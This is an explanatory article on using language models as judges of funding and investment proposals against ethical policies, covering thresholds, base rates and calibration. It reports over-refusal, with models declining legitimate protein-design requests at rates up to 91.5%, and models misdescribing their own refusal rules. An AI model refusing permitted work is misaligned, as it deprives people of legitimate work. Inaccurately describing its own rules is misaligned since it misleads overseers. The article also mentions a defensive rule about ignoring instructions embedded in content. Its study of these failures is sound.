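# Language models as judges of harm in funding and investment decisions

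## How a language model judges a proposal against an ethical policy

Funders and investors who want to keep their money out of harmful work usually write a rule against it, and somebody then has to check each application or company against that rule. Some organizations now use a language model to do this. A language model is the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which has learned from a very large body of text and can answer questions about a document. When used for this job, it is called a *judge model*. It reads a *policy* (the ethical rule, in ordinary language) and a *proposal* (a grant application, a project description or a company's record) and gives a *verdict*, usually "violates" or "does not violate". A decision to withhold funding on ethical grounds is called a *refusal*.

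People judged proposals against ethical policies before language models did. A research ethics committee reads a study's plan before the study begins and approves it, asks for changes or rejects it, chiefly to protect the people or animals involved. An investment ethics council examines companies that a fund owns or might buy and advises which ones to drop. Norway's oil fund, officially the Government Pension Fund Global, relied on such a council until a pause that led to a review of the fund's ethical rules, as Wergeland and Lydersen (2026) reported in *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk*. The review committee wants Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund, to do more of the work of following up companies, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026).

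### From the policy to the money

A funder whose policy reads "we do not fund projects that harm life" might receive an application to build a dam. The judge model receives the policy word for word, along with any definitions and examples the funder has added. It has only these and its training to work out what the funder means by harm.

The judge model also receives the text of the application, which is the applicant's own account of the project. If the applicant leaves out how many people live in the valley, the model does not have that information unless the funder supplies it.

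The model receives both the policy and the proposal in its prompt, the full text it gets as input. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) puts the policy in the system message, which holds the operator's instructions, and the material to judge in the user message. The separation matters because the applicant wrote the proposal and wants a favorable judgment. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a system that checks programmers' messages for passwords and confidential data. The system's policy file instructs the judge model to treat the user message purely as content and never to follow instructions inside it.

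The model then gives its verdict, preferably with a reason. OpenAI's guide offers formats ranging from a single character, 0 or 1, to a record with rule numbers, a confidence label and a one-sentence explanation. It recommends the longer formats, stating that the model reasons more carefully when it has to justify its answer. A reason helps a reviewer find the passage at issue, but it is weaker evidence of why the model reached its verdict. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy it was given.

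Some judge models return a number, so the funder needs a threshold to turn it into a verdict. In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built a small model that takes yes/no questions about a text and returns the probabilities of "yes", "no" and "not applicable" for each. When a test needs a plain yes or no, they compare the "yes" probability with a threshold chosen on practice examples. If a judge model gives the dam a 0.6 probability of violating the policy, the verdict is "violates" with a threshold of 0.5 and "does not violate" with a threshold of 0.7. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser scale. Its judge gives a text one score from 1 to 3 for breaches of the rules and another for practical danger. A total of 2 or 3 means safe, 4 means borderline, and 5 or 6 means unsafe.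 A model that returns only yes or no also has a threshold, but it is inside the model and the funder cannot adjust it.

What follows from the verdict is up to the funder, and there are three main uses:

- Advice: the verdict goes to a reviewer along with the proposal, and the reviewer decides every case.
- A *flag*: a "violates" verdict sends the proposal to a person for a decision, and the other proposals move on without a human check for harm.
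- Automatic refusal: a software agent (a program that takes actions by itself) controls the money and turns the proposal down, and nobody reads the reason first.

The ways of using a judge model differ mostly in who catches its mistakes. A *false refusal* is the refusal of a proposal that does not break the policy, and a *missed harm* is the approval of one that does. A reviewer who gets advice from the model can correct either error, though a busy reviewer may simply copy its verdict. Under a flagging system, a proposal flagged by mistake takes somebody an hour to review, while a harmful one that isn't flagged probably goes through unseen. When an agent acts alone, no one is there to stop either error. How often each error occurs depends on the *base rate*, the share of all proposals that break the policy. When that share is small, even a fairly accurate judge model can refuse more proposals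 wrongly than correctly.

An agent also needs a rule for when the judge model fails. Park and colleagues block the message whenever the model times out, the connection fails or the answer comes back in an unrecognizable form. That makes sense for passwords, since nobody can take back a leaked one and a blocked programmer loses little. In a grant program, the same rule would reject proposals because of technical faults, and those rejections would look like ethical ones. Such faults may not be rare, since 93 of 927 answers in Park and colleagues' main test did not follow the requested format, and the software had to extract the verdict some other way. A funder would do better to send those cases to a person.

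### Two kinds of judge model

Keyword filters, which search text for listed words, were in use long before language models. A filter for "kill" and "toxic" would block a mosquito-control project and quite possibly a cancer trial, but it would pass a dam that displaces people if the application called this only "resettlement". Keyword rules are fast and easy to check, and OpenAI's guide still recommends them for clear-cut cases.

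To build a classifier with fixed categories, developers collect thousands of examples, label each one safe or unsafe under a policy, and train the program to tell them apart. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier is never given the policy itself and has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common. Three well-known classifiers of this type are Llama Guard, with 14 policies, WildGuard, also with 14, and ShieldGemma, with 4 (Li, Zeng and colleagues, *GSPR*, 2025). Their policies cover dangers in conversations with chatbots, such as violence, harassment and self-harm. A proposal for a dam fits none of these well, and a funder who wanted a category for dams would generally have to gather new examples and train the classifier again.

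A judge model reads the policy each time it judges a proposal, so the funder can change a rule by editing the policy's text. Suleymanov and colleagues adapted their system from chatbot safety to detecting Wikipedia vandalism by replacing the policy document, and it classified 90 of 100 edits correctly.

The easiest way to get a judge model is to prompt a general one. This needs no training, and the most capable models are general. But a general model reflects its maker's ideas about what is harmful, and Suleymanov and colleagues warn that it can revert to those ideas when the user's rules differ. Accuracy also depends heavily on the prompt. In their tests, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters was right 63% of the time with a simple judging prompt and 86% with one that called for reasoning, averaged over eight sets of chatbot-safety examples.

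The alternative is a model trained to apply whatever policy it receives. The main public example is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released on October 29, 2025 as a research preview. It comes in two sizes, 120b and 20b, both with open weights, so anyone can download the model, modify it and run it on their own machines. For a funder with confidential applications, being able to run it locally may matter more than accuracy. OpenAI further trained its general gpt-oss models to label content by reasoning from a supplied policy. The approach came from Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that was rewarded in training for matching human experts' judgments. The model accepts only text, so site maps and circuit diagrams would first have to be described in words. Users can set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

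OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard for moderating online platforms, with help from ROOST, an organization that builds open safety tools. OpenAI's examples include forum posts and product reviews, which are quite different from a forty-page grant application. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform the model. Few funders will ever have that many ethical refusals to train on, so this limitation matters little here.

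It is an open question whether the specialist judges proposals better than a general model. In the nearest comparison, Park and colleagues gave the same policy on data leaks to gpt-oss-safeguard and three general models. The models stopped between 64.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 96.5% (gpt-oss-safeguard) of sensitive messages, and wrongly stopped between 1.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 14.7% (Llama) of harmless ones. All four are small by the standards of late 2026, and gpt-oss-safeguard was the primary classifier in the project that produced the policy, which may have favored it, so the ranking is weak evidence. The spread is more informative, because a funder who switches judge models should expect a different refusal rate even under the same policy.

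### "We do not fund projects that harm life"

The example policy sounds firm. Consider four proposals that might arrive in the same week:

- A health charity wants to wipe out a malaria-carrying mosquito species in one region.
- A laboratory wants to test a vaccine on ferrets, which it will infect and later kill.
- A power company wants to build a dam that will flood a valley with two villages in it.
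- An engineering firm wants to develop a sensor for a missile.

The mosquito project kills living things on purpose, so it violates the policy if "life" includes insects. The vaccine trial certainly harms animals and may save far more lives than it takes, but the policy doesn't specify whether benefits offset harm. The villagers survive the dam but lose their homes, and it is unclear whether that counts as "harm". The sensor injures nobody until an army fires the missile, so the verdict depends on what it means for a project to cause harm.

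Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, distinguish ambiguity from vagueness. A word is ambiguous when it has several distinct meanings, as "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational damage. It is vague when a single meaning has no clear boundary. "Harmful" is both, so a funder who settles on physical damage still has to decide how much of it counts. A committee would probably argue about these choices and leave a record that an applicant could challenge. Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry that a language model picks one reading and returns a confident answer, and the user may never learn that there was a choice. One of their examples is an Iowa school district that in 2023 had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" and used ChatGPT to screen its whole catalogue.

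He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, asked five open-weight models whether chatbot answers complied with 56 rules adapted from the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. Where a narrow and a broad reading of a rule gave opposite verdicts, they checked which reading each model followed by default. Overall the models leaned broad. The broad reading dominated entirely on a rule to "support and encourage life, liberty, and personal security", but most models leaned narrow on a rule about avoiding toxicity, racism, sexism "and other forms of harm". A policy against harming life combines "harm" and "life", so it is hard to guess whether a model would read it broadly or narrowly.

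On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of the five models also disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases. These are older models judging chat messages, and newer ones may well agree more often, but better reasoning cannot recover an intention that the funder never wrote down.

Experts don't share an obvious answer that a model could fall back on, either. Tveitdal (2026) reported in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* that the Norwegian review committee proposed letting the oil fund invest in companies that make nuclear weapons for NATO's recognized nuclear powers, and letting economic considerations override ethical ones. A Nordic center for sustainable finance objected that the second change would weaken the fund's climate requirements in practice. These disagreements resemble the disputes over the missile sensor and offsetting, even though the people involved had a year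 to think about them.

A funder can measure how open its wording is. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, define the ambiguity of a policy as the disagreement among readers about how it applies to concrete cases. If $\bar{x}$ is the average judgment that the policy permits a case (1 for a reader who is sure that it does, 0 for one who is sure that it does not), the disagreement on that case is

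$$d = 4\,\bar{x}\,(1-\bar{x}),$$

which is 0 when everyone firmly agrees and 1 at an even split. The policy's score is the average over all cases. Suppose that twenty colleagues read the "harm life" policy and that ten would permit the mosquito project, sixteen the vaccine trial, twelve the dam and none the sensor. The four scores are 1, 0.64, 0.96 and 0, and the average is 0.65. The number means little alone, but a second draft that scores 0.2 with the same readers and cases is clearly tighter.

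Asking a language model whether a policy is clear, instead of consulting colleagues, can be misleading. Dong et al. tested this on policies designed so that how clear they sounded did not match how much they divided readers, and the model's direct ratings ranked them in nearly the reverse of the correct order. Simulating many different readers and giving them cases worked better, though the resulting scores correlated only moderately (0.48) with those from real people.

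### The policy with its terms defined

OpenAI's guide recommends four parts for a policy: an instruction, definitions, criteria and a few examples near the boundary. It also advises against words like "generally", and in favor of a route to a human reviewer for unclear cases. Along those lines, the funder's one sentence could become this:

> Instruction: Judge the proposal by the rules below. Answer "violates", "does not violate" or "send to a person". Give the rule number and one sentence of explanation.
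>
> Definitions: "Harm" means death, injury, or the loss of a home or of the land or water that people live from. A project "causes" harm if the funded work itself does the harm.
>
> Rule 1: A project violates this policy if it causes harm to people who have not agreed to it.
>
> Rule 2: A project violates this policy if it develops or makes a weapon, or a part designed for a weapon.
>
> Rule 3: A project violates this policy if it deliberately harms vertebrate animals, unless an animal ethics committee has approved the work and the approval is attached.
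>
> Rule 4: Benefits do not cancel a violation.
>
> Rule 5: If a rule depends on a fact that the proposal does not state, or if a product has both civilian and military buyers, send the proposal to a person.
>
> Examples: Spraying against locusts does not violate the policy. A mine that moves villagers without their agreement violates it. A proposal to make a motor for both farm drones and army drones goes to a person.

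| Proposal | What the one-sentence policy leaves open | Verdict under the longer policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mosquito eradication | Whether insects count as life | Does not violate |
| Vaccine trial on ferrets | Whether benefits offset harm | Does not violate if the approval is attached; violates if the committee has not approved the work; goes to a person if the proposal is silent |
| Dam | Whether losing a home is harm | Violates if the villagers have not agreed; goes to a person if the proposal is silent |
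| Missile sensor | Whether making a part causes the harm | Violates |

A single word can greatly change what the policy bars. Fish are vertebrates, so without "deliberately" in rule 3 the policy would bar nearly every dam and most roads. A drafter tends to find such problems only by testing the text on cases. The definitions are also choices that another funder would make differently. An animal-welfare charity would never accept rule 3, and a defense investor would remove rule 2. With the longer version, the funder makes those choices in advance and in public instead of leaving them to the judge model, as the short version does.

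The rules can also be split into questions that someone could answer from the application alone, such as "Does the project move people out of their homes?" and "Have those people agreed?" Pitis and colleagues recommend splitting rules this way, but they warn that "not applicable" can mean either that the question does not arise, as with a project that moves nobody, or that the text does not settle it. Rule 5 exists for the second case, the only one that needs a person.

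Adding rules can also make a model's verdicts less reliable. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) found that judge models give verdicts on a whole set of rules that are inconsistent with their verdicts on the same rules applied one at a time. OpenAI reports small but meaningful losses of accuracy when a prompt contains several policies, and suggests 400 to 600 tokens (very roughly 300 to 450 words) as the best length. Rewording a rule can also change verdicts, even when the drafter meant only to make it clearer.

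### Harm and merit

Whether a project breaks the policy is separate from its merit, which depends on whether the idea is sound, the team able and the cost reasonable. The missile sensor may be superb engineering, and the mosquito project may rest on bad statistics. A judge model asked "should we fund this?" will mix the two questions, and nobody can tell afterwards whether a rejected applicant broke the policy or wrote a weak application. It is cleaner to judge policy and merit in separate prompts, neither of which includes the other's answer.

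Harm can't be judged separately from merit in one case. If benefits may excuse harm, somebody has to estimate the benefits, and for the ferret trial that means asking whether the vaccine is likely to work, which is a question of merit. Rule 4 bars the judge model from making that estimate, and the exception in rule 3 depends on whether an animal ethics committee's approval is attached. These committees do consider study design, because a trial too small to show anything would kill its animals for nothing, so the approval already includes a human judgment of merit.

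## Refusal rates: base rates, thresholds and calibration

*Sensitivity* is the share of violating proposals that a judge model labels "violates". *Specificity* is the share of acceptable proposals that it labels "does not violate". A model with 90% sensitivity misses one violating proposal in ten, and a model with 95% specificity wrongly labels one acceptable proposal in twenty "violates".

Suppose a funder gets 1,000 proposals, of which 20 break its policy, and refuses every proposal that a model labels "violates". If the model gives that label to 90% of the proposals that break the policy and 5% of those that don't, the funder refuses 18 of the 20 violating proposals and 49 of the 980 acceptable ones. Only 18 of the 67 refusals (27%) are correct.

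The acceptable proposals are so numerous that a small error rate among them outweighs a high detection rate among the few violating ones. With base rate $\pi$, sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$,

$$\text{share of refusals that are correct} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}.$$

The same model gives very different results at other base rates (average counts per 1,000 proposals):

| Base rate | Correct refusals | False refusals | Missed harms | Share of refusals that are correct |
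|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.8 | 49.9 | 0.2 | 3% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 2 | 27% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 10 | 67% |
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 20 | 82% |

Correct refusals outnumber false ones once the base rate passes about 5.3%. The base rate may well be higher than that for a fund that screens mining and arms companies, but it is probably far lower for a general science funder.

At a 2% base rate, raising sensitivity to 100% would increase the share of refusals that are correct only from 27% to 29%. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% instead would increase it to 65%. So when violations are rare, fairness to applicants depends mostly on specificity, although only better sensitivity reduces missed harms.

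### Test scores and real base rates

Published tests tend to obscure this problem because a large share of their examples are harmful. Suleymanov and colleagues measured 90% sensitivity and 93% specificity for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on a set of human-checked examples, close to the figures for the invented model above. About 90% of the texts it labeled unsafe were unsafe, but these figures imply that roughly 40% of all the test texts were unsafe. With the same error rates and a 2% base rate, only 21% of the "unsafe" labels would be correct.

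Even a filter with a much better score can produce mostly false refusals when the base rate is low. In the main test of their data-leak filter, Park and colleagues counted 13 misses and 17 false alarms in 927 messages, an accuracy of 96.8%. At a 2% base rate, about 60% of that filter's refusals would be false.

Accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are right) is a poor guide here. The model in the worked example is 94.9% accurate, but a program that approved everything would be 98% accurate. *Jev-Guard* (2026) reports a classifier with 85% accuracy on content safety that wrongly flagged 54% of the safe items. Its accuracy was still that high because about three quarters of the items were unsafe. A funder who used it where only 2% of proposals were harmful would refuse roughly 550 of every 1,000.

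Models also differ in which error they make more often. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested a range of models on about 1,400 items from seven safety tests, half of the items harmful. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%. These are small models, but GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial one, still wrongly flagged 10% and missed 19%. The items are mostly chat prompts and short statements, so the rates won't carry over to grant applications. A funder should measure both error rates on its own past proposals rather than rely on one published score.

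### Choosing a threshold

The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a proposal breaks the policy, $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of a false refusal and $C_{\text{missed}}$ the cost of a missed harm. Refusing is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$. Approving is a mistake with probability $p$, so its expected cost is $p\,C_{\text{missed}}$. Refusing is cheaper when

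$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}} < p\,C_{\text{missed}}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{missed}}}.$$

If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false refusal, the funder should refuse a proposal when its probability of harm reaches 1/(1+9), or 0.1. This means refusing even a proposal that is 90% likely to be acceptable.

The same reasoning applies to the 67 refusals. Suppose a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false refusal, which counts as one unit of loss. The model's 49 false refusals and two missed harms then add up to 67 units, while approving all 1,000 proposals would miss 20 harms, a loss of 180 units. The funder does better with the model even though nearly three quarters of its refusals are wrong. If a missed harm were only twice as bad as a false refusal, the funder would do better to approve everything. The two options are equally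 good when a missed harm is about 2.7 times as bad.

How much worse it is to fund a harmful project than to reject a good one can vary by rule. The factor is much larger for a dam that would flood two villages than for, say, a badly supervised ferret trial. So it makes sense to give each rule its own threshold, which also means asking the model for a separate probability under each rule.

Many people would object to weighing a breach of an ethical rule against benefits at all, because doing so seems to concede that a large enough benefit would justify the breach. Some ethical rules are absolute. When a funder says it will never pay for a chemical weapon, it means that no number of vaccines would change its decision.

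An absolute rule against funding weapons settles what to do with a known weapon, but a funder rarely knows that a project is one. A proposal for a spray nozzle might have a 3% chance of being part of a weapon, and if any chance above zero were enough for refusal, the funder would have to refuse nearly everything. So the absolutist needs a threshold too, though it may be very low and may depend on how much care the rule demands rather than on the consequences of mistakes. This threshold balances the risk of funding a weapon by mistake against the risk of refusing a harmless project by mistake, so it is compatible with a policy that never lets a project's benefits excuse a known violation.

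The reply doesn't fully answer the objection. A funder that approves fifty proposals, each with an independent 4% chance of a breach, has an 87% chance of funding at least one breach. A limit on the risk of each proposal therefore can't ensure that a whole program never breaks an absolute rule. The absolutist could answer that the rule forbids *knowingly* funding weapons, but then setting the threshold just means deciding how high the risk must be for the funder to count as knowing.

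### Working back to the base rate

A refusal rate of 6.7% does not mean that 6.7% of the proposals break the policy. A funder that knows its model's error rates can correct for them. The refusal rate $r$ is the sum of the correct and the false refusals, $r = s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)$, and solving for the base rate gives

$$\pi = \frac{r + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language models. In the worked example, (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02, which recovers the true 2%.

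It is easy to trust the formula too much. With 95% specificity, even a pool with no violations produces a refusal rate of about 5%, so an observed rate of 4% gives a negative estimate of the base rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to count overlapping comments in reviews of scientific papers, sets negative estimates to zero. For a funder, a clearly negative estimate is also a sign that the assumed specificity is wrong.

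The denominator, $s + c - 1$, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when J is small, because a slight change in the refusal rate then produces a large change in the estimate.

Even a good judge leaves a lot of uncertainty about the base rate when violations are rare. If the specificity in the example were 94% or 96% instead of 95%, the same 6.7% refusal rate would imply a base rate of 0.8% or 3.1%. Estimating specificity to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 proposals that people have already judged acceptable. Sensitivity is even harder to estimate, because at a 2% base rate a funder has to examine about 5,000 proposals to find 100 violations. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends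 publishing the corrected figure with a confidence interval, but few funders have enough past cases to make that interval narrow.

A judge that misses most violations makes them look rarer than they are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge of automated customer transactions that caught about a fifth of the defects. If such a judge flagged one transaction in ten, the true defect rate would be between 29% and 56%. In one set it flagged none, and no formula can recover a base rate from that result, so a funder whose judge model never refuses anything has learned almost nothing about its applicants.

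The correction also assumes that the error rates stay constant, but they may differ if a funder measures them on health research and then opens a call for robotics.

### Two meanings of a calibrated refusal rate

"Calibrated" can mean that a model's stated probabilities match how often violations occur, so that about 30% of the proposals it scores at 0.3 break the policy. People also use the word when the overall refusal rate matches a target, as when a funder believes 2% of proposals are violations and the judge model refuses 2%.

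A judge model can meet a target refusal rate or be calibrated in the probability sense without being able to identify harmful proposals. If 20 of 1,000 proposals are harmful, a program that refuses 20 at random meets a 2% target exactly, but on average only 0.4 of its refusals are correct. Two judge models with the same refusal rate may also refuse almost entirely different proposals. A model that gives every proposal a 0.02 probability of being harmful is perfectly calibrated in the probability sense, but it cannot distinguish harmful proposals from harmless ones.

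Adjusting a model until its total refusals match the number of violations can override the funder's judgment about how many false refusals to accept for each harm avoided. A funder that sets a threshold of 0.1 has decided to accept several, so a well-calibrated model will normally refuse more proposals than there are violations. Forcing the refusal rate down to 2% raises the threshold without anyone having reconsidered that decision. A matching total also doesn't justify any single decision, which matters when decisions end up in court, as in the case over US humanities grants.

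Calibrated probabilities can also become inaccurate when the base rate changes. Suppose a model was calibrated on a test with equal numbers of violating and acceptable proposals, so that 90% of the proposals it scored at 0.9 were violating. If the base rate falls to 2% and nothing else changes, the odds of a violation shrink by a factor of 49, and a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of only about 0.16. A score of 0.8 would correspond to about 0.08, which is below the 0.1 threshold. A funder who treated the scores as probabilities would refuse proposals far too often.

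### How far to trust a model's confidence

The usual measure of calibration in the probability sense is *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort verdicts into groups by confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share that was right, and average the gaps, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

A model that reports 90% confidence in 100 verdicts and gets 75 of them right has an error of 15 points.

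Researchers can get a confidence figure by asking the model to state one or by reading off the probability it assigned to the word it chose as its answer. They used to prefer the second method, but it is becoming less practical. Hsiao (2026) notes in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* that Claude models have never exposed these probabilities and that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro. Even where the probabilities are available, they may be useless. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) found in *VERDI* that they rise above 0.999 when the model has to answer in a fixed machine-readable format, and that on three Qwen models they tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

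Hsiao tested the stated confidence of ten commercial models on 2,700 items. The task was to check whether a text was faithful to its source, so it is only a stand-in for judging harm. With an ordinary prompt, the calibration error ranged from 8.0 to 17.7 points. When Hsiao added a warning that the model had been overconfident in the past and an instruction to argue both sides before answering, the error fell for every model, to between 3.3 and 13.5 points. Nearly all the improvement came from the warning, which a funder could add to a prompt in one sentence. Newer models weren't consistently better calibrated. GPT-5.4's error fell from 12.7 to 9.1 points, and that of the much older GPT-4o from 8.0 to 4.1. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found something similar with 15 models on general questions, where the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

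Content moderation is closer to the funder's task, and Hu found all six general models overconfident there. Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged almost everything, was off by 3 points on harmful items and 73 on benign ones, a gap that its average error concealed. Hu reduced each model's overall error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 by rescaling its confidence with a single number fitted on labeled examples. Rescaling changes who gets refused at a threshold of 0.1, though not at 0.5, so a funder who considers one kind of mistake worse than the other has more reason than most to do it.

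Asking the model to justify its verdict, as OpenAI recommends, can make it harder to set a useful threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a safety classifier that reasons first with one that only gives a label. The reasoning classifier gave 99.8% of its scores as zero or one, so moving the threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 changes almost none of its verdicts. With false alarms limited to 1%, it kept about a tenth of its sensitivity. The label-only classifier had a calibration error of 4.3 points, which rescaling reduced to 1.5. A funder that wants both a useful explanation and a usable threshold may therefore have to give up one or run two models.

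### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Developers train chatbots to decline dangerous requests, but the chatbots sometimes also decline harmless ones that sound dangerous. Researchers call this *over-refusal*. Declining a request means not doing the task, which is different from a funder rejecting a proposal. A judge model might decline to read an application about anthrax vaccines, leaving the funder with no verdict. The same caution might also make it more likely to answer "violates" for proposals on mosquito eradication or cancer drugs. Over-refusal benchmarks measure only how often models decline requests, so they are indirect evidence about verdicts.

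Over-refusal is a small problem on ordinary requests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that three open-weight models declined between 2.3% and 4.3% of 100,000 real user prompts, some of them perhaps rightly. Results are more mixed on tests built to provoke over-refusal. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six commercial models on several such test sets in August 2026 and counted a reply as a refusal only if two other models both classified it as one.

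| Collection of harmless prompts | Number of prompts | Share declined, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4% to 2.8% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2% to 32.8% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2% to 45.2% |

Current models make almost no errors on XSTest, an older set, but they still make errors on the newer sets. The percentages exclude requests that the provider's filter blocked before or during the model's answer. For Claude Opus 5, the filter blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, nearly three times as many as the model declined. A funder should treat these blocks like other technical faults and send the blocked requests to a person.

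Scientific proposals seem to be a hard case. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions with nearly the same wording but different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or a toxin or protein from the most tightly controlled organisms. In May 2026, they gave all 141 prompts to 19 models five times each. Refusal rates for the human-protein prompts, which were legitimate research requests, ranged from 0% to 91.5% across the models.

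A model's overall refusal rate was a poor guide to how well it distinguished harmless versions of requests from risky ones. Kimi K2.6 declined 94.6% of all requests but scored only 0.04 on Youden's J, because it declined both versions almost equally often. Grok 4.20 declined 46.3% and had the best score, 0.79. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the refusal rate for human proteins rose from 33% to 77%. Both models declined every request in the riskiest group, so the change brought no gain there. Weidener and colleagues think a filter around the Claude models accounts for much of this, since nearly all the refusals carried the same stated reason.

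The riskiest group includes legitimate research, so declining it is not always correct. Helping to design a protein is also much more hazardous than judging an application about one, so a model that refuses to help with the design may be willing to judge the application. Even so, a funder of biology would be wise to test a judge model on a few dozen old, uncontroversial applications before relying on it.

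### Models' accounts of their own rules

A funder who asks a model how strict it is needs to know whether the answer is reliable. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) tested this by having four models describe their own policy, including any exceptions, for each of 45 kinds of harmful request. The models then received actual requests in fresh conversations, without the stated rules, which produced 47,496 observations. The score was the share of cases in which a model's behavior matched its rule.

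Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.25, DeepSeek-V3.1 0.29, GPT-4.1 0.55 and o4-mini, the only reasoning model, 0.80. In most mismatches, a model claimed that it always declined a kind of request and then complied with one. DeepSeek, for example, stated an absolute rule against religious proselytizing but wrote a post promoting Hinduism when asked. o4-mini's high score covers only 71% of the categories, because Mittal left out the 29% in which it gave no usable account of its rule. All four models stated the same type of rule in only 5 of the 45 categories.

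The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The questionnaire's request for precise commitments may have led the models to make more absolute claims than they otherwise would. DeepSeek-V3.1 was one of the four models tested and also classified the stated rules, though a second model gave the same classification in 87% of cases. The audit doesn't show how well a model applies a policy that a funder supplies, because the models worked from their training alone. But it is a good reason to measure a judge model's error rates on real cases instead of asking the model about them.

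### Sending uncertain cases to people

A funder can also use costs to decide which proposals to flag for human review. Suppose a review costs 1 unit, a false refusal 20 and a missed harm 180, which keeps the ratio of nine to one. If the reviewer is always right and $p$ is the probability of harm, automatic approval is cheapest when $180p < 1$, and automatic refusal is cheapest when $20(1-p) < 1$. The funder should therefore approve automatically below 0.6%, refuse automatically above 95%, and send everything in between to a person, rather than use a single threshold of 10%.

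That result strongly favors people, but it also requires the model to be well calibrated at the extremes, where both cut-offs lie and overconfidence does the most damage. A model whose scores are all near zero or one would send almost no one to review.

In the worked example, flagging the 67 proposals instead of refusing them would require 67 reviews and spare up to 49 applicants a false refusal. To catch the 2 missed harms, the funder would also have to find and review the "does not violate" verdicts most likely to be wrong.

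Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained and tested a small second model to predict whether a language model's content moderation verdicts were right. The second model used the language model's answer probabilities, its stated confidence and two special answers, one for missing evidence and one for gaps in the policy. A funder would need to ask the applicant about missing evidence and improve the policy where it had gaps.

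GPT-4o mini made 150 errors on about 900 text cases. The trained selector sent 148 cases (16%) to reviewers, while a simpler rule, which escalated a case whenever the model's two most likely answers were close in probability, sent 331 (37%). Judging from the reported costs, both caught about 100 of the errors, so the selector needed less than half as many reviews for a similar result. The gains were smaller or absent for some models on a harder set of videos.

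The headline saving, from $132 to $38, is less convincing. The cost formula adds the cost of the errors that remain and also subtracts a credit for the errors that reviewers catch, which counts the same benefit twice. The reviews and remaining errors alone cost about $122, compared with $127 for trusting the model every time. Escalation saved so little because Bachar and colleagues assumed that a review cost 64% as much as an error. In a grant program, an hour of reading surely costs much less than a wrong decision, so the case for escalation is stronger there if the reviewers are usually right.

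Escalation works only if errors cluster among the uncertain verdicts. In Hu's tests, reviewing the least confident cases lowered the error rate among the rest for every model, though by very different amounts. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which passes uncertain cases to a stronger model instead of a person, found that every judge tested was near chance but still confident on prose with no reference answer. Grant applications also lack a reference answer, though checking them against a written policy may be easier. The cut-off for escalation should therefore come from the funder's own labeled cases. However, *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) explains that existing methods typically assume the labeled cases come from the same population as the new ones.

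The hardest errors to find are policy violations that the model confidently approves. In the worked example, 933 proposals pass and 2 of them break the policy. A reviewer who rereads 100 randomly chosen approved proposals has about a one-in-five chance of seeing either violation.

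## Experiments that reword the policy

A funder could write its policy as "we do not fund projects that harm life" or as "projects that harm life do not get our funding". Both sentences bar the same projects, so a judge model should give the same verdicts under either. To check this, researchers keep the cases fixed, reword the policy and measure the share of verdicts that change, called the *flip rate*.

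### Wording and run-to-run variation

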